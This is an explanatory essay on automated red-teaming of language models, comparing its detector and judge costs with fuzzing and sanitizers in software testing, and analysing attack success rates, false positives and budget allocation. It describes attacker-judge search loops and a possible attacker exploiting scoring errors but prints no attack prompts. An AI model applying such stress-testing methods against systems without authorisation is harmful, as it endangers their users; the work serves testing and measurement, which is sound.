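# The cost of detecting failures in automated red-teaming, and how it shapes what is found

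## The testing loop and the part that detectors play in it

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before an adversary or an unlucky user does. In a large language model, which is software that generates text in reply to a prompt, the faults are harmful responses, such as a working plan for a crime, another customer's phone number, or encouragement of a user's delusion. People can write the attacking prompts by hand, but this is slow and expensive. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the prompts and sends them to the model in large numbers. Nobody can read all the responses, so software usually also decides which ones are failures. Leading AI companies now work this way. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's effort to train one attacking model that can test any target, including future models.

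The model or system under test is the *target*. An *attempt* is one adversarial input and the response to it, and a *campaign* is an automated search against one target under a fixed budget. The *detector* decides whether a response is a failure. It can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a person, or a second language model, called a *judge*, that reads the response. Each decision takes time and money, so the choice of detector affects both how many attempts fit within the budget and which failures the campaign finds.

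Software testers faced this trade-off years earlier, in a technique called fuzzing.

### Fuzzing, and errors that do not crash

A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it a very large number of machine-made inputs. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the documentation of a widely used open-source fuzzer, describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. The tester supplies a few starting files, for instance small images if the program reads images. These form a queue.
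2. The fuzzer takes a file from the queue and trims it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies of the file by flipping bits, overwriting numbers with extreme values, deleting or duplicating blocks, or splicing two files together.
4. It runs the program on each copy. Counters built into the program record which parts of the code the run passes through. This record is called *coverage*.
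5. If a copy takes the program along a step between two pieces of code that no earlier input reached, the copy joins the queue and becomes raw material for later rounds.
6. If a copy makes the program crash, or hang beyond a time limit, the fuzzer saves it for the developers.

The loop depends on speed. AFL++'s developers advise aiming for more than 500 runs a second, and the example screen in their documentation shows 27.4 million runs in eight and a half hours. The loop also depends on coverage. Crashes are too rare to guide a search, but inputs reach new code often enough for the fuzzer to use this to choose which inputs to work on further.

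However, a program crashes only when something goes visibly wrong, such as when it tries to use memory that does not belong to it. Many errors stay inside the program's own memory, and the program keeps running. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a record holds a seven-byte name, followed directly by a flag that marks the user as an administrator. If the program copies eight bytes into the name, the eighth overwrites the flag. The program doesn't crash, and an ordinary user may now have an administrator's rights. *Sand* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a different case, from the image library libtiff. The code releases a block of memory and normally gets a new one before writing, but on one unusual path it writes to the released block, an error called a use-after-free.

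To see such errors, testers compile the program with a *sanitizer*, a set of extra checks that expose hidden memory and logic errors when the program runs. The best-known one, *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012), keeps one extra byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory to record how many of the eight the program may touch. The compiler inserts a lookup of this record before each read and write. The sanitizer also places forbidden margins around each block of memory and keeps released blocks off limits for a while before the program can reuse them. Any access to forbidden memory stops the program with an error report, so the fuzzer, which already watches for crashes, can detect the error. Checking nearly every memory access slows the program, and Kong and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 3.6 times across 12 programs.

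### The same loop around a language model

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework behind the automated red-teaming systems it surveys. An attacker, usually a language model, proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a detector scores the exchange. The attacker then uses the score to adapt its next prompt. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one pass through the loop as four random draws: a starting prompt *s* from a dataset, an adversarial prompt *a* given *s*, a response *y* given *s* and *a*, and a judge's report *r* given all three. Repeating the same starting prompt can therefore produce a different attack, a different response and, if the judge is a sampled language model, a different verdict.

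Automated red-teaming makes far fewer attempts than fuzzing. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a bank's guardrails, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Each round made 12 attacks for each of 4 goals, so a run of 50 rounds made 2,400 attempts. A fuzzer doing 500 runs a second makes that many in about five seconds.

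Some failures appear only after several turns, so the search for them branches into a tree of possible conversations. In *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026), an auditor model plays the user. The search tries two possible next messages in each of four conversations, scores the eight results and continues with the best four. A 12-turn audit of one behaviour therefore requires 96 responses from the target.

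### Steering the search and producing the number

In this loop, the detector's scores determine which prompts the attacker builds on, and its verdicts add up to the figure reported to whoever commissioned the test.

Fuzzing uses separate signals to guide the search and to identify failures. Coverage, which takes little compute to measure, guides the search, while crashes and sanitizer errors are reported as failures. An attacker who can see only the target's text has no record of which branches were taken. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early red-teaming tool modelled on AFL, the fuzzer from which AFL++ descends. AFL keeps an input if it reaches new code, but GPTFUZZER has no coverage data, so it keeps a prompt template if a judgment model classifies the response as a success. The detector therefore replaces coverage as the guide for the search and has to run on every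 attempt.

Steering the attacker and reporting failures make different demands on a detector. To steer, it has to rank responses, including the many that fall short of failure. The scorer in Liu and colleagues' loop gives each response a compliance score between 0 and 1, and the attacker learns from the whole range, since a weak refusal is progress over a firm one. The report counts only scores below 0.25 as breaks. A detector could rank responses well but put that threshold in the wrong place, in which case the search would go well but the reported number would be wrong.

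Using one detector for both jobs is simple and common. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark reuses the toxicity scores recorded during the attacker's training in its final evaluation. A response that the detector wrongly flags can then count twice, once as a reward for the attacker and once as a success in the report. Liu and colleagues checked their early runs by hand and found that the number of wins could overstate the number of confirmed failures. Some of the excess came from faults elsewhere in the pipeline, and they caution that a scoring error does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it.

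Jao and Lampinen use separate detectors for the search and the reported result. During the search, they rank conversations with an estimate that is read from the target's internal activations and takes little compute. Afterwards, a judge scores every turn for the reported result. But using two detectors guards against errors only if they make different mistakes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reran a jailbreaking experiment in which one classifier picked the most promising response and another decided whether it counted. The success rate was only modestly lower than when the deciding classifier did both. The original experimenters had trained the two classifiers in the same way on similar data, so the classifiers probably shared many mistakes.

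### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a campaign collects 1,000 responses, of which 20 are harmful. The detector flags 16 of the harmful responses and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that the detector flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are real failures (16 of 65, or about 25%). The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that the detector counts as successful (65 of 1,000, or 6.5%), whereas the true rate is 2% (20 of 1,000).

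*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls ASR a standard metric throughout the literature. It is the only one of these four figures that a campaign produces without further work, because the other three require someone to check which responses were actually harmful.

If 20 of 1,000 outputs are failures, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 outputs. About three in four of its flags are wrong because failures are so rare. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. This detector's accuracy is 94.7%, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%.

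Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true rate of failure, then on average

ASR = recall × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α).

With the numbers above, the ASR is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.065, or 6.5%. A target that never failed would still show an ASR of 5%. If the true rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the ASR would rise only from 6.5% to 8%.

ASR is also ambiguous because papers use different denominators. Purpura and colleagues define it as successful attacks over total attempts, the sense used in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published ASRs are shares of attack goals, where a goal counts as met if any one of many attempts at it succeeds. A prompt that succeeds once in a hundred tries has an ASR of 1% per attempt, but over 392 tries, the limit in one well-known method, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. False positives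 accumulate in the same way. At a 5% false-positive rate, 50 harmless responses to one goal would produce at least one flag 92% of the time, if the errors were independent. Readers therefore need to know the denominator and the number of tries before they can interpret an ASR.

### How far the comparison with fuzzing goes

In both software testing and automated red-teaming, most attempts find nothing. In Kong and colleagues' 24-hour runs, an average of 1.3% of inputs triggered a bug, and in one program only 16 of 4.6 million did. Jao and Lampinen likewise note that a well-aligned target yields few positive scores. Yet the standard loop checks every attempt, and a judge's check can cost more than the attempt itself. When Jao and Lampinen ranked conversations with a judge instead of their cheaper estimate, they took the median of three calls to a large model for each response, so steering an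 audit of 96 responses took 288 judge calls before any final scoring.

Serebryany and colleagues state that AddressSanitizer has no false positives, and LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, advises anyone who thinks they have seen one to look again. The documentation lists one exception, a check for container overflows that can raise a false alarm when only part of a program is instrumented. Sanitizers also have bugs. *UBfuzz* (2024) counted 29 reports of incorrect sanitizer behaviour in two major compilers over five years, two thirds of them about false alarms. That proportion probably reflects what people notice, since developers see false alarms but a missed error produces no report. AddressSanitizer also misses some errors by design. It overlooks a stray write that lands in another valid block, and tools of its type cannot detect the overwritten administrator flag described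 earlier. A fuzzing campaign's list of confirmed bugs is therefore close to a lower bound on what its inputs triggered.

An ASR can be higher or lower than the true success rate, because judges err in both directions. Chouldechova and colleagues collect examples of false positives from earlier studies. Two detectors often marked a safe style of response from Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, as harmful, but seldom made this mistake on other models. Another detector flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges fail systematically when the material they see differs from what they were built for, and a campaign that searches for unusual responses routinely produces such material.

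Repeating a test gives less consistent results with language models than with most programs. AFL++ measures how consistently a program behaves when it receives the same input again, and most programs score 100%, so a developer can usually reproduce a crash by rerunning the file that caused it. Language models usually sample their words, so a prompt has some probability of causing a failure and may not cause one on a given attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain prompts, with no jailbreak added, for which an earlier study had reported a 31% attack success rate on the 2023 model Llama 2 from one response each. With 50 responses per prompt at a high-randomness setting, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges and settings, so the gap is not all due to repetition, but one clean response is still weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

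Finally, a sanitizer applies a settled definition of failure, because what a program has allocated determines which bytes it may touch. "Harmful" has no such definition until someone writes one, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies seldom do. They compared ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, taken from a published test set, with the relevant OpenAI policy. Compliance would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Human review does not remove the difficulty, since panelists commonly disagree about what counts as a successful attack, as Purpura and colleagues note. Success also depends on the goal of the attack. A response that leaks a phone number breaks a privacy policy, but Liu and colleagues would not count it as a success if the attack had a different goal.

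All the rates in the table depend on this definition. If the reviewers adopted a stricter policy that reclassified 30 of the 49 false positives as real failures and changed no other labels, recall would rise from 80% to 92%, precision from 25% to 71%, and the true failure rate from 2% to 5%. The detector's output and the ASR of 6.5% would stay the same.

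## How software fuzzing reduced the cost of sanitizers

Sanitizers slow down every run, so a fuzzer can test fewer inputs in a fixed amount of computer time. Researchers have tried to reduce this slowdown by making the checks faster and by running them less often. AFL++ now includes a tool that runs sanitizers on only a small share of inputs.

### What sanitizers cost

Two other sanitizers are widely used alongside AddressSanitizer. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose results the C and C++ languages leave undefined, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store. MemorySanitizer catches conditional branches that depend on memory the program never initialized.

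In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Kong and colleagues measured how much each of the three sanitizers slows fuzzing. They let AFL++ fuzz a program without sanitizers and saved the first million inputs. They then timed the plain program and a copy compiled with each sanitizer on those inputs, averaging ten repetitions. All copies processed the same inputs, so the differences in speed came from the sanitizers and not from the fuzzer's choice of inputs.

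| Sanitizer | Average runs per second | Average slowdown | Range over 12 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,941 | | |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | 1,160 | 2.0 times | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| AddressSanitizer | 539 | 3.6 times | 2.4 to 6.0 |
| MemorySanitizer | 42 | 45.5 times | 11.7 to 68.4 |

Without sanitizers, the programs' speeds ranged from 410 to 2,964 runs a second. With MemorySanitizer, they all fell to between 35 and 45, so a run took 22 to 29 milliseconds almost regardless of what the program did. This suggests that most of the time went into starting and ending the program rather than into the checks. A sanitizer sets aside a large range of memory addresses for its records whenever a program starts. AFL++ starts a separate process for each input by default, as *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) explains, so the fuzzer repeats this preparation every time. Duck and Roychoudhury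 (2022) put the slowdown from AddressSanitizer at 2.36 times and cite research that attributes the extra time to startup and shutdown.

Testers can avoid much of this overhead with AFL++'s persistent mode, in which one process handles many inputs, but one input can then affect the next, which makes errors harder to trace. In *CombiSan*, Marini, Gorter and colleagues (2026) used persistent mode on eight common test programs. Fuzzing first with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer together, and then with MemorySanitizer, had a combined slowdown of 7.9 times. Kong and colleagues used different programs, so the comparison is rough, but MemorySanitizer's slowdown in this mode is clearly far less than 45 times. A published slowdown therefore applies only to a particular way of running the program.

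### Making each check cheaper

One remedy is to redesign the sanitizer. AddressSanitizer's large record of memory suits long-running programs because they set it up only once. FuZZan replaces this record with more compact ones and, during fuzzing, switches to whichever is fastest for the program.

Another tool, ASan--, analyses the code before the program runs and removes a check if another check already covers the same access. For instance, if a program reads the same address twice in a row and releases no memory in between, the second check cannot find anything new. Two other tools that Kong and colleagues describe are riskier, because they could remove a check that would have found a bug. SanRazor uses data from running the program to remove checks that are probably redundant, while ASAP removes checks until the program meets a speed target.

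The speedup from ASan-- varies. In tests by Kong and colleagues, it compiled only six of 12 programs, and those ran between 1% and 14% faster than with AddressSanitizer. Earlier tests with the older fuzzer AFL had shown a gain of more than 40%. More recently, *RangeSanitizer* (Gorter and Giuffrida, 2025) reports up to 70% more throughput with AFL++ than the best previous design.

Redesigning a sanitizer takes considerable work, and developers have to maintain the modified version. The redesigned checks take less compute, but they still run on every input, even though very few inputs trigger a bug.

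### Tracing only the inputs that reach new code

Sanitizers are not the only source of delay. A fuzzer also records coverage on every run, although most inputs reach no new code. UnTracer, a tool for fuzzing programs without their source code, avoids most of this work:

1. It places an interrupt at the start of every block of code that no input has reached.
2. It runs each input on this version of the program. If the input stays within familiar code, it meets no interrupts and runs at nearly full speed.
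3. If the input hits an interrupt, it has reached new code. UnTracer runs it again on a second version that records coverage in full.
4. It removes the interrupts from the blocks that the input reached.

The overhead falls towards zero as the campaign proceeds, because fewer inputs reach new code. However, UnTracer's interrupts show only that a run reached a block, not which block it came from or how many times a loop repeated. AFL++ uses both to decide whether to keep an input. HeXcite, a later tool, restored this information while still tracing only the inputs that need it.

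Even removing all the overhead of coverage tracing would barely speed up a fuzzing campaign that uses sanitizers. Kong and colleagues cite a median overhead of 15% for the coverage method in AFL++, compared with 237% to 6,836% for AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer. But the method for reducing tracing, which gives every input a fast run and only the few that look new a slow one, can also be applied to sanitizers.

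### Running sanitizers on a few inputs

Kong and colleagues did this with SAND, a tool they built on AFL++. It works as follows:

1. The tester compiles the program several times: once without sanitizers but with coverage counters, and once for each sanitizer or compatible group of sanitizers.
2. The fuzzer runs every input on the plain program.
3. SAND takes the coverage record and keeps only the set of steps between pieces of code that the run took. It ignores their order and how often each occurred. This set is the run's *execution pattern*.
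4. SAND looks up the pattern in a table of patterns it has already seen. If the pattern is there, the fuzzer moves on to the next input.
5. If the pattern is new, SAND adds it to the table and runs the input on every sanitized copy. If one of them reports an error, SAND saves the input.

Recording the full sequence of steps would distinguish more runs but would be too slow. AFL++ already collects the information for the simpler pattern, and computing and looking up a short fingerprint of that pattern slowed fuzzing by only 0.7% on average.

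The use-after-free in libtiff, the image library mentioned earlier, shows how this works. In Kong and colleagues' simplified version of the code, line 1 releases a block of memory and line 24 writes to whatever block the program then holds. There are four ways to get from one to the other:

| Lines | What happens in between | Result at line 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 → 6 → 24 | The program has no address for an old block, so it requests a new one | Safe |
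| 1 → 3 → 12 → 20 → 24 | The old block was too small, so the program gets a larger one | Safe |
| 1 → 3 → 12 → 16 → 17 → 24 | The attempt to enlarge the block fails, so the program requests a new one | Safe |
| 1 → 3 → 24 | The program has an old address and the old block was large enough, so it requests nothing | Writes to released memory |

Suppose the first input takes the path in the top row. Its pattern, {1, 3, 6, 24}, is new, so SAND runs the input with the sanitizers, which find nothing. SAND then skips the sanitizers for every later input with that pattern. When an input takes the path in the bottom row for the first time, its pattern, {1, 3, 24}, is also new. AddressSanitizer stops the program at line 24, and SAND reports the bug.

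In this example the faulty run takes a step that no safe run takes, so a filter that checked only for new code would also work. Other bugs require an unusual combination of familiar steps. In infotocap, a program that processes descriptions of text terminals, a function normally writes to a buffer in one of three branches. A fourth branch moves ahead without writing. If a run uses only the fourth branch, the program later reads memory that it never filled. If an earlier safe run had used the fourth branch together with one of the others, the faulty run would reach no new code, but its pattern would still be new because it would lack the steps through the other branches.

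Across the 12 programs, between 0.01% and 8.1% of inputs had new patterns, with an average of 2.1%. Kong and colleagues also report that an average of 96.6% of bug-triggering inputs had unique patterns, though only 72.8% did for the image program imginfo.

The 96.6% is probably the share of bug-triggering inputs whose patterns differ from those of safe runs, including many that repeat the same faulty pattern. It is not the share that SAND sends to the sanitizers. In the audio converter wav2swf, 7.3% of inputs triggered a bug and all of those supposedly had unique patterns, yet only 0.01% of all inputs had unique patterns. The numbers come from separate experiments, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. SAND needs to check each bug only once, so the number of distinct bugs it finds is a better measure than the 96.6%.

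### Bugs found with and without the filter

Kong and colleagues fuzzed each of the 12 programs for 24 hours, ten times with each setup. They sorted the crashes by cause, partly by hand, to compare how many distinct bugs each setup found.

| Setup | Distinct bugs in all runs | Average per program in one run |
|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | 43 | 1.8 |
| MemorySanitizer on every input | 45 | 2.0 |
| AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer on every input | 102 | 5.9 |
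| SAND with all three sanitizers | 154 | 7.8 |

SAND ran 75% as many inputs as fuzzing without sanitizers, and 2.6 times as many as fuzzing with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer on every input. The paper gives its advantage over MemorySanitizer as 15 times in the abstract and 150 times in the evaluation, but the measured slowdown suggests a figure closer to 34 times.

These figures come from the 2024 version. By the time Kong and colleagues completed the final version in February 2025, they had extended the evaluation to 20 programs. They again reported that SAND found significantly more bugs than every alternative and missed none that the others found.

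Fuzzing without sanitizers was the fastest setup and found the fewest bugs. More than three quarters of SAND's 154 bugs could not be detected without a sanitizer, however fast the program ran. The PDF reader pdftotext was an exception, because all of its known bugs crashed the program even without a sanitizer. Fuzzing it without sanitizers found five bugs, and fuzzing it with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer found three. The sanitizers were not needed to detect these bugs, and they reduced the number of inputs tested.

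SAND's lead over AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer is partly due to its third sanitizer, MemorySanitizer, which detects uses of memory that the program never initialized. These account for 45 of the 154 bugs SAND found. Without them, SAND would lead by 109 bugs to 102. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from adding a detector that was too slow to run on every input, and less from running more inputs.

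Even with a filter this selective, sanitizer checks add noticeable time. If 2% of inputs go to a sanitizer that takes 45 times as long as a plain run, the checks take 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 times as long as all the plain runs together. SAND added less time than this on average because new patterns were much rarer in some programs, appearing in less than 0.4% of inputs in five of the 12. The share also falls during a campaign, because nearly every pattern is new at first and most have already appeared later on.

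### Filter settings and the bugs they miss

Testers can choose how strict the filter is. Kong and colleagues' documentation for AFL++ describes three settings:

| Setting | Inputs that go to the sanitizers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `coverage_increase` | Those that reach new code, which AFL++ keeps in its queue anyway | Almost no overhead, but misses about 15% of bugs |
| Default | Those with a new set of steps | Close to the speed of fuzzing without sanitizers |
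| `unique_trace` | Those with a new coverage record, including roughly how often each step occurred | Sends 4 to 10 times more inputs, with much lower throughput |

The documentation recommends the strict setting, `unique_trace`, to testers who are very worried about missing bugs. If the default setting sends 2% of inputs to the sanitizer, the strict one sends 8% to 20%. An AddressSanitizer run takes 3.6 times as long as a plain run, so the checks would add 29% to 72% to the time for the plain runs. A MemorySanitizer run takes 45 times as long as a plain run, so the checks would take 3.6 to 9 times as long as the plain runs, and most of the benefit of filtering would be lost.

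The settings also depend on the program behaving consistently. An input that can take different paths on different runs keeps producing new patterns, so too many inputs go to the sanitizers. The documentation advises testers who see a sharp drop in throughput to check for this problem and change the setting.

The filter is most likely to miss bugs that depend on a data value and leave the path unchanged. Suppose a program reads a number from a file and uses it to look up an entry in a 100-entry table without checking that it is in range. The numbers 50 and 150 take the program through the same code. If 50 arrives first, the sanitizers find nothing, and SAND will not run them on 150 unless the bad lookup changes what the program does afterwards.

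A data error can change a program's execution pattern. Kong and colleagues describe an integer overflow in the code behind pdftotext that makes a count wrap around to a small number. The program then allocates too little memory, overruns it, and behaves very differently from a normal run. Many other data errors evidently change the pattern too, since SAND's 154 bugs include 41 integer overflows and 32 overflows of heap memory, which a program requests while it runs.

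Their argument is weaker for loops. They cite a buffer overflow in wav2swf that happens when two loops run unusually many times, and note that this long sequence of steps is unique. But the default pattern ignores repetition, so a loop that runs ten times looks the same as one that runs ten thousand. The overflow is noticed only if it also changes some other step. The strict setting keeps approximate counts, so it could detect the difference directly.

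SAND was somewhat less reliable on mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, where it averaged 7.8 bugs a run, compared with 7.9 when AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checked every input. In some runs, SAND missed a bug that the unfiltered setup found in all ten. A safe input sometimes had the same pattern as a faulty one, and if the safe input came first, SAND marked the pattern as seen and never checked the faulty one.

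Running such a campaign for longer does not help, since SAND keeps skipping the pattern however many faulty inputs arrive. Starting a new campaign can help, because a faulty input may be the first with that pattern. Kong and colleagues found that SAND missed no bugs when they pooled all ten repetitions, so a tester who runs one campaign has less assurance. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the result in theory. When a cheap detector decides which of a language model's responses a more expensive judge will read, it can likewise cause some failures to be missed however long testing runs.

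Kong and colleagues suggest that the method could work for other checks that take a lot of computation, such as comparing the outputs of two programs that should agree, but say this needs further study. The AFL++ documentation warns that the execution pattern was designed for the bugs that the three common sanitizers catch. Anyone looking for other kinds of bugs would probably need to define and test a new pattern.

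SAND also conflicts with UnTracer and HeXcite, because they stop recording code once an input has reached it, while SAND needs a complete record of every run to recognise new combinations of familiar steps. Recording coverage adds little running time compared with sanitizers, so testers who have to choose will usually save more time with SAND.

### Sanitizers that interfere with each other

Some sanitizers also cannot share a program. AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer, for example, both keep records about each part of memory but lay them out in incompatible ways. MemorySanitizer can share a program with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but it becomes less reliable. Marini and colleagues show a three-line program that adds 1 to a number that was never set and then makes a decision based on the result. MemorySanitizer detects the error when it runs alone but misses it when UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer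 is also present. This appears to happen because UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer marks the code it adds as exempt from other checks, which interrupts MemorySanitizer's tracking of the unset value.

AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer work together, but sanitizers usually stop the program at the first error, so an error found by one can keep the other from finding later errors in the same run. *ASanity* measured how often this happens with AddressSanitizer alone. It used 814 reports of reads outside the permitted memory from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and reran the inputs without stopping at the first error. Almost 5% of the inputs went on to cause a more serious error, such as writing to forbidden memory. A developer who saw only the original report might reasonably have given it low priority.

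Minor errors can even block a campaign. Marini and colleagues found programs in which UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reported an error on every input. In another project, the developers deliberately ignored some integer overflows because similar software did the same. If the sanitizer stops the program at one of these known errors every time, the fuzzer never tests the code after it.

SAND avoids the compatibility problem by giving incompatible sanitizers separate copies of the program. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* describes a fuzzer for programs that run on graphics processors. Its tool for recording coverage could not run alongside Nvidia's sanitizer, so the fuzzer adopted SAND's approach and uses the two in separate runs. Even with separate copies, an early error can still hide a later one within the same copy. SAND's filter could make this worse, since it would skip later inputs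 with the same pattern even though the sanitizer had checked only part of the first run.

Marini and colleagues built CombiSan, a sanitizer that puts all three kinds of check in one program. It keeps two bits for each byte of memory, one for whether the program may access the byte and one for whether the program has written to it, so a single lookup can check both. CombiSan records each error it finds and lets the program continue. After the run, the fuzzer examines the recorded errors and ignores any undefined operations it already has on record.

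CombiSan also uses a fast check to determine when to run a slow one. Reading uninitialized memory is often harmless, because a program may copy a value and never use it. CombiSan therefore records every such read and, when a read is of a new kind, reruns the input with Valgrind, which can detect whether the program uses the value. Combined checking tools like Valgrind make programs run 10 to 20 times slower, which is too slow for every input. CombiSan records which reads were harmless and does not check them again.

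This memory could create the same blind spot as SAND's table of patterns, since an instruction can be harmless in one situation and cause an error in another. To reduce the risk, CombiSan identifies a read by the instruction, the three most recent function calls that led to it, and the suspicious read before it. In early tests, tracking more function calls led to more Valgrind runs but no new bugs. Marini and colleagues found no sign that CombiSan missed errors that MemorySanitizer caught. In principle it can still miss some, because it treats memory allocated in external libraries as initialized.

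With all three kinds of check, CombiSan slowed fuzzing by a factor of 4.7, compared with 7.9 for separate campaigns. Marini and colleagues also ran it on ten projects that OSS-Fuzz tests daily, for five 72-hour runs each, and found 81 new bugs. Of these, 38 were uses of unfilled memory. The researchers had deliberately chosen projects that did not use MemorySanitizer, so daily fuzzing had been running without the detector most likely to reveal these errors. Another 13 bugs crashed the program even without a sanitizer, and daily fuzzing had missed those too.

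## Dividing a budget between attempts and detection

Sanitizers slow down a fuzzing campaign, whereas detectors usually cost a red-teaming campaign money that could have paid for more attempts. A short calculation shows when a more accurate detector is worth running fewer attempts.

### Recall per dollar

Suppose a campaign has a budget B. Each attempt costs a, which covers the attacker's work and the target's response, and each verdict costs d. If the detector checks every attempt, the number of attempts the budget pays for is

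N = B / (a + d).

A *failure mode* is a kind of harmful response that shares a cause or a subject, and it counts once however often the campaign triggers it. Suppose each attempt triggers a given failure mode with probability p, and the detector's recall for it is r. Each attempt then reveals the failure mode with probability rp, and the campaign finds it at least once with probability

P = 1 − (1 − rp)^N.

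When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pBr/(a + d)). The choice of detector changes only r and d, so the detector with the larger r/(a + d) is more likely to find a rare failure. This ratio is the detector's recall per dollar spent on an attempt and its check. The choice matters much less for common failures, because almost any detector will catch at least one of the many examples.

The rule also fits the earlier result for pdftotext, where sanitizers slowed the fuzzer without improving recall.

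### An illustrative $1,200 campaign

This example uses invented prices and recall figures to show how far the two detectors can differ. The budget is $1,200, each attempt costs $0.002, and the failure occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

| Detector | Cost per verdict | Recall for this failure | Attempts | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | $0.010 | 95% | 100,000 | 61% |
| Cheap detector | $0.0002 | 70% | about 545,000 | 98% |
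| Cheap detector with a weak spot | $0.0002 | 5% | about 545,000 | 24% |

Running the judge on an attempt costs five times as much as generating the attempt, so five sixths of the budget goes to detection. The cheap detector misses a far larger share of the failures it is run on, but the same budget covers more than five times as many of them.

The cheap detector loses its advantage if its recall for this particular failure falls to 0.95 × 0.0022 / 0.012, or about 17%. Below that, the judge is the better choice. If the cheap detector's recall is zero, it will miss the failure however many attempts are made.

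The average recall in a detector's documentation is not enough to decide how to divide the budget, because 70% could mean two things. The detector might have a 70% chance of flagging any harmful response, or it might flag every example of 70% of failure modes and never flag the rest. In the second case, more attempts cannot raise its chance of finding a randomly chosen failure mode above 70%. If the judge's 95% works the same way, the $1,200 campaign has a 70% chance of finding a one-in-100,000 failure with the cheap detector and a 60% chance with the judge. With $12,000, the chances are 70% and 95%. The judge becomes the better choice at about $1,600.

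Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a multi-turn jailbreaking method, treats judge errors as independent in its analysis. But it warns that a judge that misreads one conversation may also misread others with a similar structure. Testers therefore have more reason to worry about a detector's weak spots when planning a large campaign than a small one.

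### When the stronger judge wins

The result reverses when attempts are expensive. Suppose the target is an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Each attempt costs $2, and having the judge read the long record of what the agent did costs another $0.05 (these prices are also illustrative). A budget of $1,200 then buys 585 attempts with the judge or 599 with the cheap detector. For a failure that occurs once in 500 attempts, the chance of finding it is 67% with the judge and 57% with the cheap detector. The cheap detector would need a recall of 93% to match the judge.

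At the verdict prices from the first example, the two detectors are equally good when an attempt costs about 2.7 cents. The cheap detector is better when attempts cost less than that, and the judge is better when they cost more.

False positives can also change the answer. So far, a flagged failure has counted as found, but someone still has to recognise it among the false flags. Suppose the cheap detector flags 5% of harmless responses, the judge flags 1%, and reviewing each flag takes $0.50 of a person's time. Review then adds 2.5 cents to the average attempt with the cheap detector and half a cent with the judge. If the $1,200 must also cover review, it pays for only about 44,000 attempts with the cheap detector and about 71,000 with the judge. The chance of finding the one-in-100,000 failure falls to 27% with the cheap detector and 49% with the judge. A tester can reduce the cost of review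 by having a better detector check the flags before a person does.

### A related result from software testing

Software testers have studied a similar question, whether to run many random tests or fewer systematic ones. Böhme and Paul's *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* and its longer version, *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), compare two idealised testers. In their model, the program's possible inputs fall into k groups, and within a group either every input reveals the same error or none does. The random tester picks inputs blindly and may pick from the same group many times, but each test uses only one unit of the budget. The systematic tester first analyses the program so that every test comes from a group not yet tried, but each test uses c units.

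Both testers want to reach a given *degree of confidence* x, which means that the groups they have tried contain at least a share x of all inputs. The systematic tester progresses steadily, covering an average of n/(ck) of the inputs after n units. The random tester starts faster but slows down as more of its tests repeat groups it has already tried. If all k groups are the same size, the random tester covers 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n. With 100 equal groups and c = 2, random testing covers 55% of the inputs after 80 units and systematic testing covers 40%, and both reach 80% after 160 units.

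For any x of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, Böhme and Paul show that random testing is expected to get there first if c exceeds approximately

1 / (e · x(1 − x)).

At 90% confidence, the bound is 1/(2.718 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. In the derivation, q is the share of inputs in the smallest group, and c can be at most about ln(kq/(1 − x)) / (xkq). This expression is largest when kq = e(1 − x), and substituting that value gives the bound.

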